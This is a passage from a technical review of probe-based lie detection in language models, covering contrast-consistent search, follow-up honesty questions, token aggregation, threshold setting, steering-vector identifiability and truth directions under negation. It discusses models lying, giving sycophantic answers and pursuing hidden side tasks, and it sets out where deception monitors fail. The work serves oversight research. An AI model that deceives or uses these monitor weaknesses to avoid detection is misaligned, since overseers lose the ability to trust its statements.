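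The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training on real activations would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance, and many CCS runs learned to identify the added word perfectly. The runs differed only in their random starting points.

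In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and included her opinion, which was also random. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is a serious problem for lie detection because a model may represent what a user or a fictional character would say, and those views can be as consistent as its own. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same problem.

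They also found that principal component analysis, which ignores the consistency loss, made similar predictions to CCS. This suggests that the predictions depend mostly on the paired texts and that both methods pick up whatever differs most between them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption that once normalisation has removed the largest difference, the "Yes" or "No" ending, the next largest must be knowledge, when it could be something else.

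Negating the statement itself gives a further check. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, add "Yes" and "No" to both a statement and its opposite, and compute a contradiction index:

CI = p(statement, Yes) · p(opposite, Yes) + p(statement, No) · p(opposite, No)

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 for the statement and 0.88 for its opposite, and "No" the rest, the index is 0.77. If the "Yes" probabilities are 0.92 and 0.14, the index is 0.20. A probe that tracks a feature of the topic, such as the banana, would fail this check because that feature stays the same when the statement is negated. But a probe that tracks Alice's opinion could pass, since her opinion could reverse along with the statement. The pairs in this work also contrast harmful claims with safe ones, so they mainly test whether a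 model separates harmful claims from safe ones.

### Choosing the tokens and asking a follow-up question

The Apollo probe takes the obvious approach of reading every token in the answer, apart from the reasoning, and averaging their scores. But most tokens in a long answer have nothing to do with the lie, and the subject and format of the conversation also affect the scores.

A follow-up question creates a token at which the model's honesty is the only subject. Hollinsworth and colleagues add "Did you respond truthfully?" to a transcript and write the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes." and once as "No.". They score the activations for each version and take the difference:

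contrast score = score under "Yes" − score under "No"

If the original answer was a lie, "Yes" is another lie and should get the higher score. If the original answer was honest, "No" is the lie and should score higher.

The subtraction removes bias that comes from the context. Suppose a probe tends to give high scores to anything in a long coding session:

| Transcript | Score under "Yes" | Score under "No" | Contrast score |
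|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coding session | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Lie in a short chat | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The honest session looks more suspicious than the lie on the "Yes" scores alone. But the coding context raises both of the honest session's scores, so subtracting one from the other ranks the two transcripts correctly. When Hollinsworth and colleagues average probes over layers, they convert each score to a probability before subtracting, so a constant bias cancels only approximately.

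The subtraction can't correct for a change in what the model represents as true. A model may give a wrong answer that it represents as true, then represent that answer as false when asked whether it is correct. Replying "Yes" would then contradict what the model represents as true, even though the original answer did not.

For questions such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", the lie is "No", so the order of subtraction is reversed. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask such questions after every action an AI agent takes. The wording matters most for small models. On one set of agent tasks, changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 for a 2-billion-parameter model, but by at most 0.06 for models in the same family with 9 billion or more parameters.

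Cooney and colleagues ask the model whether it lied in its last message, let it answer "yes" or "no", and apply a probe to the activation at that reply. To train the probe, they prompt the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, so either reply can follow a deceptive answer. Asking "did you lie?" worked slightly better than asking about honesty or truthfulness, with a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for each alternative.

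The question doesn't have to mention lying. In a method by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which Cooney and colleagues also tested, the model answers 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its statement. A classifier then uses only output probabilities to look for a pattern in how strongly the model prefers "yes" to each. When Cooney and colleagues replaced those probabilities with activations, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

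One can also ask the model to act as a monitor. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, quote a conversation in a new prompt, ask a question about it, such as whether it contains violence, and fit a probe to the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. They tested this on a version of GPT-4o, with tasks that included detecting harassment and spotting wrong answers to factual questions. The monitoring prompt made probes more accurate, especially when they had few labelled examples or when the test data differed from the training data. With enough examples, probes could also be substantially more accurate than the model's own "yes" or "no".

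The extra accuracy requires more computation because the model has to process the conversation again. If the instruction comes first, it has to do so for every category. Tillman and Mossing therefore also tried putting the whole instruction at the end, so that the model processes the conversation once for all categories and only the last few tokens change.

The model answers a follow-up question as the speaker, but it answers a monitoring prompt as a reader of someone else's text. This doesn't change the right answer about whether the text is violent, but it might change the right answer about whether the text is a lie, because the text could be false even if the model didn't represent it as false when writing it.

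### Combining scores across tokens and layers

If the classifier reads many tokens, it has to turn their scores into one number. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, each scoring −1, except for a lie of ten consecutive tokens that each score 4. Compare it with an honest answer of the same length in which a single stray token scores 4:

| Rule | Answer with the lie | Honest answer with one stray token |
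|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −0.95 | −0.995 |
| Highest single token | 4 | 4 |
| Highest moving average, half the weight on the newest token | about 4 | 1.5 |
| Highest average over any ten consecutive tokens | 4 | −0.5 |

The lie barely changes the plain average, and the maximum doesn't distinguish it from the stray token. The last two rules, which appear in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), detect a run of high scores.

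An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It multiplies each token's activation x by two learned vectors, q for importance and v for the score:

score = Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ)(v · xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ)

The result is a weighted average in which tokens with a high q · x count most. Probes often have several such pairs of vectors and add their results. The version by Kramár and colleagues first passes the activations through a small neural network. While detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, they found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Their alternative takes the highest v · x across tokens for each pair instead of the weighted average.

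The best rule seems to depend on the task. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the plain average was among the best three of the five rules McKenzie and colleagues compared for spotting high-stakes conversations. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging activations scaled to the same length did much worse than reading only the last token.

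Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and compare four kinds of probe. They fit two of these kinds to each layer separately and then average them across layers. The table lists these designs alongside the single-layer ones.

| Probe | What it reads | How it produces one score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One layer, one token | Dot product with a direction |
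| Layer average, linear or small network | Six layers, one token | A separate probe for each layer, then the average |
| Attention | One layer, many tokens | Learned weighted average over tokens |
| Covariance | Six layers, many tokens | Joins the layers, then uses the average and how the activations vary together across tokens |
| Axial | Six layers, many tokens | A small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers |

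The axial probe compresses each activation to 256 numbers and passes the resulting grid of tokens and layers through four blocks. Each block first updates every position with information from earlier tokens at the same layer, then exchanges information among the six layers at each token. For 1,000 tokens and six layers, these two steps take about 6 million comparisons per block, while comparing every position in the grid with every other would take 36 million.

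For a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, the layer-averaged linear probe has 24,582 parameters and the axial probe has about 7.3 million. On held-out FIBS transcripts, the single-layer linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.925 and the axial probe reached 0.998. These transcripts come from the same sources as the training data, but on new agent tasks the gap was much smaller for most large models.

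Unlike a linear probe, the axial probe has no single vector that researchers could steer with to check whether the model uses what the probe detects.

### Setting the threshold

The last step is to choose a threshold score for flagging an answer. Cooney and colleagues set it to flag 1% of the answers in Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. These harmless answers must go through the same steps as the text under test. For instance, if the probe reads the reply to a follow-up question, the same question must be asked after each Alpaca answer.

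A small error in setting the threshold can change the main result. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the Apollo probe, they found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, although the probe classifies answers by their average score. Long answers contribute more tokens than short ones, so the two percentiles can be quite different. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of lies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

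The false alarm rate also holds only for text similar to the calibration text. A threshold set on short everyday answers may produce far more false alarms on long coding sessions. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid this in their main agent tests by setting each threshold on the honest steps of the test itself. This allows a fair comparison between detectors, but a deployed monitor would need a threshold chosen in advance.

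Even a correctly set threshold can produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 1,000 are knowing falsehoods, and a classifier catches 95% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 950 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 other answers, which is 9,990 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

If half of the answers were lies, as in many test sets, 99% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct in the original example, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.095% without catching fewer lies. Such a low rate is hard to measure, because 1,000 harmless answers would produce only about one false alarm.

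Catching 95% at a 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic for some current probes. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false claims by AI agents under pressure. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%. If the stricter setting performed the same on the million answers, it would raise 189 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

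A probe can still be useful as a first filter. In the original example, it flags about 11,000 of the million answers, few enough for a slower and more expensive check. If that check also caught 95% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, about 90% of the answers flagged by both stages would be lies. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if the same answers are hard for both to classify. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds to combine the stages. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model.

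## Theoretical arguments for and against treating concepts as directions

Linear probes and steering vectors both treat a concept as a direction. There are theoretical reasons to expect training to produce such directions, at least under simplified conditions. But a vector can steer a model well without being the direction the model uses for the concept. Changing the vector's length may also completely change its effect.

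### Why training might produce directions

A language model computes its output probabilities from dot products. After the last layer, it has a vector f for the text so far and a vector g for each token that could come next, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(f · g). For any two tokens, such as "king" and "queen",

log [p(king) / p(queen)] = f · (g_king − g_queen)

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that training favours representing concepts as directions. They model language as a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "male". A text determines the values of some of these concepts, and the next token reveals the values of all of them.

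Suppose a text leaves gender open, and the odds of male to female don't depend on the other concepts. A model that has learned these odds must give "king" and "queen" the same probability ratio as "man" and "woman". So f · (g_king − g_queen) equals f · (g_man − g_woman) for every such text, where f is the model's vector for the text and each g is its output vector for a word. The two differences between word vectors therefore have the same component in the space spanned by these f vectors, and that shared component is a gender direction.

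The assumption about odds is strong, since real texts may mention kings and queens in a different ratio from men and women. Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second argument, which relies on gradient descent instead. When a text makes the gender clear, training pushes the probability of the wrong word towards zero. This requires g_king − g_queen to point towards texts about men and away from texts about women. Many vectors meet this requirement, but gradient descent tends towards the one that separates the two kinds of text by the widest margin. The words "man" and "woman" require the same separation, so g_man − g_woman ends up pointing the same way.

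Jiang and colleagues prove that concepts become directions in a simplified training problem, with fixed text vectors and only two contexts, one for each value of the concept. In their simulations, this happened even when the dependencies between concepts were random, and some of the theory's predictions also held in LLaMA-2. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model of language, and uses the same linear structure to explain linear probes and steering vectors.

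The vectors in Jiang and colleagues' proofs directly produce the output probabilities, whereas researchers usually probe and steer at middle layers. Truth also fits the theory less well than gender does, because the word that makes a sentence true varies between sentences. There is still reason to expect models to represent truth in some form. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a system trained only to predict text may track truth because doing so helps it predict. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but still produced minds that track truth in some domains.

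### The best single shift

The mean-difference theorem of Im and Li holds whether or not the model represents the concept as a direction. It concerns a single vector v that researchers add to every negative activation h⁻ to bring it close to its positive partner h⁺. Im and Li measure the error as the average squared distance that remains:

L(v) = E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

where E is the average over contrast pairs. They assume that the positive and negative activations have finite averages, which is always true of a finite dataset. The theorem states that the mean difference minimises L.

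To see why, write d for the difference h⁺ − h⁻ within a pair and m for the average of d over all pairs. The error then splits into two parts:

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²

The cross term is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. The first term doesn't depend on v, and the second is zero only when v = m.

In the toy example used earlier for the extraction methods, the two differences were (3, −1) and (3, 3), and their average is (3, 1). Steering with the average gives the lowest mean squared error of any single vector, but it still misses each positive activation by a squared distance of 4. Steering with (3, −1) instead reaches one positive activation exactly but misses the other by a squared distance of 16, so the mean squared error is 8.

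The theorem covers only distances between activations, so it doesn't predict what the model will write. Squared distance counts every direction equally, but later layers may respond strongly to some directions and barely to others. The theorem also applies to any two sets of paired texts, so it would give a best vector even if the sets differed only in topic. Im and Li note that the vector that is best on average can be poor for a particular input, and steering does push behaviour the wrong way on some inputs.

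A single shift may also be the wrong kind of change. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied how activations change when the prompt changes, for example from "What topic is this text about?" to "What emotion does this text express?". They fitted increasingly flexible maps from the activations under one prompt to those under the other, then tested each map on new texts or images by replacing an activation at one layer with its mapped version.

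Adding one vector shifts every activation by the same amount, so the distances between texts stay the same. It can't regroup texts by emotion if the model had grouped them by topic. Across six models, shifts, rotations and uniform scaling explained much of the change an instruction made to the activations, and brought the models' answers closer to those under the target prompt. But only an affine map, in which every new entry is a weighted sum of all the old entries plus a constant, nearly reproduced the target grouping. Adding one vector therefore seems to be a useful approximation that leaves out part of what an instruction does.

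### Different vectors with the same effect

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that researchers can't conclude from successful steering, as they sometimes do, that they have found the model's own direction for a concept, because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect.

Their argument begins with a linear approximation. Let o(h) be the model's logits, the scores that it converts into token probabilities, when the activation at one layer is h. For a small enough steering coefficient c,

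o(h + cv) ≈ o(h) + cJv

where the matrix J records how much each logit changes when each entry of h changes slightly. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. The vectors v₀ that satisfy this condition form the null space of J, and any multiple of such a vector satisfies it too.

Suppose activations have three entries and the later layers ignore the third. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 50) then have the same effect, although they are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only 0.06.

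The two vectors would give very different scores as probes, however, because the third entry would dominate the score along (3, 1, 50). This weakens Zou and colleagues' argument that a reading vector is more trustworthy if it also steers. A vector may steer well because of one component, while its readings depend mostly on another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the later layers are smooth enough for the approximation, that steering can affect the output at all, and that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait. The proof also needs J to have a null space, which isn't guaranteed because models typically have more logits than activation entries. For this they rely on evidence that outputs effectively depend on fewer dimensions. Another gap is that J changes from prompt to prompt. Two vectors are fully equivalent only if their difference has no effect on any prompt, a much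 stricter condition than having no effect on one.

They tested the idea on a Llama model and a Qwen model with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to each steering vector, then used classifiers to score the trait in the resulting texts. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

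These results are weaker evidence than they look, because a vector of length 1 may be tiny next to the steering vector. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector, the logits changed a lot. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 118. Random perpendicular directions are therefore not in the null space, even if they don't change the trait scores. In another test, on different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

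They also compared mean-difference vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d stayed below 0.27. Because d measures the difference between the two sets of steered texts, it would also be low if both vectors had little effect.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* gives more direct evidence that a concept can have several working vectors. It studies function vectors, which researchers extract while a model performs a task shown by examples in the prompt. Adding a function vector while the model processes another prompt makes it perform that task. For the same concept, the function vector from open-ended questions was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions. Attention heads chosen because they represented a concept consistently across formats gave more stable vectors, and they were mostly different from the heads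 that produced the function vectors.

### One direction that steers for four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) tested two tenets of that hypothesis: that a vector's length represents a concept's intensity, and that adding vectors combines concepts.

To test whether a vector's length represents intensity, Hewitt used gradient descent to train one vector v and four coefficients, c₁ to c₄. Adding c₁v steered the model only for the first of four tasks, adding c₂v only for the second, and so on. One task was to write responses with negative sentiment. If length represented intensity, a longer vector should have produced more of the same behaviour, but it produced a different behaviour.

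Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for their own task. Adding them together steered the model toward an unrelated third task, although it should have combined the first two.

Both results are possible because the later layers are not linear. Under the approximation in Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof, doubling the coefficient would double the change in every logit. Hewitt's vectors must be long enough that this approximation fails, so the proof no longer guarantees that two vectors are equivalent.

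Critics could object that these vectors are unnatural, since an optimiser searched a high-dimensional space for a vector with a strange property, and the result need not correspond to any feature the model uses. Hewitt sees no reason to regard mean differences as more natural, because averages of activations are odd objects too, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better with less damage to the text. He challenges anyone who relies on naturalness to define it in a way that excludes his counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

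Better steering doesn't settle the question, because a vector can be better at changing behaviour but a worse guide to how the model represents a concept. Hewitt's experiments show that such vectors exist, but not that ordinary steering vectors behave like them. Some ordinary vectors may do so to a lesser degree, since the model declined to comment more often when Li and colleagues steered it strongly towards truthfulness.

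Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. His results count against the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, but leave open the weak version, that only some are. Testing a steering vector at one coefficient therefore gives little evidence about how it will behave at another, and two vectors that work separately still need to be tested together.

### Searching steering vectors for the expected concept

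If a steering vector for a concept contains the model's representation of that concept, we should be able to find that representation in the vector. Shukla (*Behavior Is Not Representation*, ICML 2026) looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set.

Shukla made steering vectors for 950 concepts with four methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among each vector's top 20 features. It was at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors computed by formula, without gradient descent, appeared to match some features, but these mostly concerned formatting and syntax. The vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the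 most but were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

The main objection to decomposing steering vectors with sparse autoencoders is that the autoencoders learn to decompose activations, while a steering vector is a difference between activations. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two problems when they decomposed a corrigibility vector from the same model.

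Sparse autoencoders can misrepresent steering vectors, partly because they add a constant to each feature's score. These constants suit ordinary activations, but a steering vector is much shorter, so the constants largely determine its scores. When Mayne and colleagues decomposed a vector of zeros, four of its top five features were also in the top five for the corrigibility vector. Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve this, because the constants offset a component that ordinary activations share, and the subtraction that produces a steering vector removes that component.

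The autoencoder also allows only positive amounts of each feature, while a difference between activations can contain negative amounts. Of the features active on either side of the contrast pairs, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. The autoencoder's output shows these features as absent, and it can also show an unrelated feature as present because that feature points roughly the opposite way.

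Decomposing the vector directly could therefore miss the right feature even if the vector contains it. Shukla compares the recovery rates with chance baselines, which guard against accidental matches but not missed ones. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the results.

The right angles between trained vectors and concept features are harder to explain this way, because comparing angles doesn't require a decomposition. But they don't prove that the concept is missing. In the three-entry example, (3, 1, 50) contained (3, 1, 0) and was still almost at right angles to it. The comparison also assumes that the autoencoder's features are the model's real concepts, which Hewitt disputes.

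*Steerable but Not Decodable* found a similar gap with function vectors. Some steered the model with over 90% accuracy, but converting them directly into token scores gave incoherent lists of words. A small nonlinear probe recovered the missing information in five of ten such cases, but no decoder tried recovered it in the other five. The paper's explanation is that these vectors hold instructions for a computation rather than its answer.

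### When a readable pattern counts as a belief

A validity classifier needs more than a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. The pattern has to play the part of a belief in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Labelled statements |
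| Coherence | The readings respect logic and don't depend on wording | Negations, paraphrases and combined statements |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | Subjects absent from the training data |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Change the representation and observe the output |

High accuracy on labelled statements shows only that a probe meets the accuracy condition. It doesn't show that the probe detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any set of statements that people can label with confidence. The probe might instead detect whether a claim is easy to verify online, or whether most people in the West believe it. Debatable claims would help to separate these properties from truth, but nobody can label them reliably.

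A probe for truth also can't be perfectly accurate, even in principle. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) bases this argument on the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truth. An example is the sentence "This probe classifies this sentence as false", which is true if the probe classifies it as false, and false if the probe classifies it as true. This rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, but not one that is reliable on ordinary claims. A validity classifier also has a different target, since it is meant to detect what the model represents as true rather than what is true.

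Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities a probe assigns to "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Accuracy doesn't guarantee coherence, since some accurate probes fail when the statements contain "not". Coherence is also not enough without the other conditions. Contrast-consistent search rewards coherent answers but can still pick out a character's opinion instead of the truth.

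Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't use a probe trained on geography to read its beliefs about medicine. A method more complicated than a single direction would also meet the requirement if it worked the same way across subjects.

Only an intervention can test whether a model uses a representation. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. This is better evidence than making the model call a statement false, since a vector could do that by making the word "false"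 more likely. But it is hard to predict in general how the output should change, because an honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from accurate beliefs but write different things.

A representation can influence the output without being accurate. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* studied three models that had to judge whether arithmetic statements were correct. It found a subspace, a small set of directions, that could change wrong judgements into right ones. On new examples, however, a probe on the subspace predicted the model's judgement perfectly but the correct answer no better than chance, so the subspace did not appear to represent arithmetic truth.

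The subspace might encode a mistaken belief, or only the answer the model is about to give. This matters for lie detection because a classifier that detects the upcoming answer will label every lie as true. To distinguish the two, researchers need cases where the model says something it doesn't represent as true.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, included such cases when they trained classifiers to check whether models were truthful in denying that they are sentient. Of the four conditions, they judged that the classifiers seemed to meet accuracy and use, and partly met coherence. They found some support for uniformity because their results stayed the same with different training data. As evidence of use, they cite one classifier whose readings remained stable when instructions made the models answer deceptively, and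 the classifiers' ability to detect models denying knowledge they very probably had. This suggests that the classifiers weren't just reading the answer the model was about to give. It doesn't show that the models relied on the representations the classifiers read, because Kaiser and Enderby didn't test whether changing those representations changed the answers.

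## Experiments that read truth from labelled statements

Most research on truth directions starts from sentences that people have labelled true or false. A researcher runs a model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", records the activation at the last token of each, and fits a probe that separates the true statements from the false ones. The researcher then applies the same probe to statements about other topics or in other forms.

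A probe's accuracy on its training sentences is almost no evidence that it has found a real pattern. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted one of its probes to 1,116 sentences about cities, using activations with 4,096 entries. When each activation has more entries than there are sentences, a linear probe can nearly always match any set of labels, even random ones. Testing the probe on held-out city sentences shows whether it has found a real pattern, but only new topics and new sentence forms can show whether that pattern has to do with truth.

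### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell made this design well known with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Their statements covered six topics, including cities and animals, and their probe was a small nonlinear network. After training on several topics, the probe could classify statements about a topic left out of training. The labels mark only whether each statement is true, although the title mentions lying.

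In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that a single direction could separate true statements from false ones, and that it carried over to other topics and sentence structures. They chose where to read the activations by changing them at different places and seeing which changes affected the model's output. Their probes were less accurate on new data, but the drop was smaller when the training set included negated sentences.

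Negation was a serious problem for the earlier probes. A probe that detects truth should classify "Paris is not in Australia" as accurately as "Paris is in France". But when Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on negated versions of their statements, accuracy dropped by roughly 20%, according to Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*.

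### Why a probe can be perfect on plain sentences and inverted on negated ones

Suppose a probe detects only whether the city and the country in a sentence belong together:

| Sentence | True? | Do the names match? | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | True |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | False |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | True |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No | False |

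The probe classifies every plain sentence correctly but misclassifies every negated one. If the training data contains only plain sentences, it can't show whether the probe is detecting truth or a match between names.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (*Truth is Universal*, 2024) proposed that models represent both properties, along two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain sentence and −1 for a negated one. Apart from a constant, the activation is then roughly

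h = τg + τpq

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning reverses when the sentence contains "not". The product τp is +1 exactly when the names match, as the table shows.

On plain sentences p is always 1, so g and q always appear together and the probe learns something close to their sum. If g and q are at right angles, the score of a sentence along g + q is

(g + q) · h = τ(‖g‖² + p‖q‖²)

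This is τ(‖g‖² + ‖q‖²) for plain sentences, which always has the right sign, and τ(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²) for negated sentences, which has the wrong sign whenever q is longer than g. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated sentences solves the problem, because q then no longer helps predict the labels.

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. They fitted a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, probes trained on plain city sentences were almost perfect on other plain city sentences. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning that the probes scored nearly every false negated sentence above nearly every true one.

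At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and g about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers g dominated, and a probe trained on plain sentences alone could also classify negated ones. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage at which the model has matched the names but only partly processed the "not".

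A researcher who tests only on plain sentences would see nearly the same accuracy at layer 7 as in the middle layers, and would have no reason to avoid layer 7.

### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

Probes sometimes classify statements more accurately than the model does in its own answers. For example, a model may be confident that Sting, the singer of the Police, is a police officer, even though a probe can find the right answer in its activations. Some researchers took such cases as a sign that models lie.

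*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three reasons why a probe and a model's answers disagree. In confabulation, the model answers confidently but the probe's output is close to 50%, which suggests that the model has no settled view. In deception, the probe is confident of the right answer and the model confidently gives the wrong one. In heterogeneity, the probe is more accurate on some questions and the model's answers are more accurate on others.

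Confabulation explained much of the probes' advantage. On uncertain questions, the probes were better calibrated, so their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right, but they didn't give many more confident correct answers than the model. When Liu and colleagues plotted the probes' predictions against the model's, they saw no notable cluster of cases that looked like deception. Combining the two could also be more accurate than using either alone, as expected if they rely on partly different information.

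Models have little reason to deceive anyone when they answer ordinary factual questions, so this result doesn't show how often they lie under pressure. But it does mean that a mismatch between a probe's output and a model's answer is weak evidence of a lie.

### One truth direction or several

Azizian and colleagues trained linear probes on seven question-answering datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Their main experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions worked on other trivia questions, but for most other pairs of training and test datasets, the probe did much worse than one trained on the test dataset's own task.

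The directions also differed, with most pairs having a cosine similarity below 0.5. The directions for two trivia datasets that transferred well had a similarity above 0.7, and across all pairs the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59. When Azizian and colleagues limited each probe to a few entries of the activation, probes for different tasks mostly used different entries.

The word "orthogonal" overstates this result. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Many of the probes may therefore share something, though too little for reliable transfer.

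Azizian and colleagues also used different labels from those in the city experiments. They had the model answer each question and labelled whether its answer was correct. A model that gets an answer wrong usually isn't stating something it represents as false, so the probe has to find signs of error or uncertainty. The signs of an arithmetic mistake could easily differ from those of a half-remembered fact, even if the model represented the truth of statements the same way across subjects.

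Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specific truth directions coexist. They built a dataset of true and false statements of five types:

| Type of truth | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
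| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

For the ethical type, "true" means most people would consider the described behaviour acceptable. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of the five types worked well on the other four. This is good evidence for a shared direction, because a probe trained only on definitions had no examples of fiction or ethics to learn from.

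The same probes failed on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One contains what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lies. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of a user who claims expertise and prefers a certain answer. They counted the model's second answer as a lie if it switched to the user's answer, and as honest if it kept its original one.

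A switched answer isn't always a lie, though, because the user's claimed expertise may have changed what the model represents as true.

The other dataset reverses what the user expects. Its prompt begins "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", so a true statement counts as the lie because it goes against the instruction. A probe that tracked only literal truth would get every label backwards and have an AUROC near 0, while one that tracked whether the model was following the instruction honestly would have an AUROC near 1. The probes' AUROCs were near neither value. This failure is less worrying than it looks, because a true statement that the model represents as true is not a knowing falsehood, and a validity classifier shouldn't flag it.

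#### What joint training shows

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. They conclude that a general direction exists even though training on one domain often fails to find it.

Such a direction can exist even when the domains have nothing in common. Suppose true and false trivia statements have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false arithmetic statements have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 0) classifies all the trivia correctly but gives every arithmetic statement a score of 0. The direction (1, 1) classifies both kinds perfectly because it is the sum of two unrelated directions. It would fail on a third kind of statement whose true and false activations differed only in a third entry.

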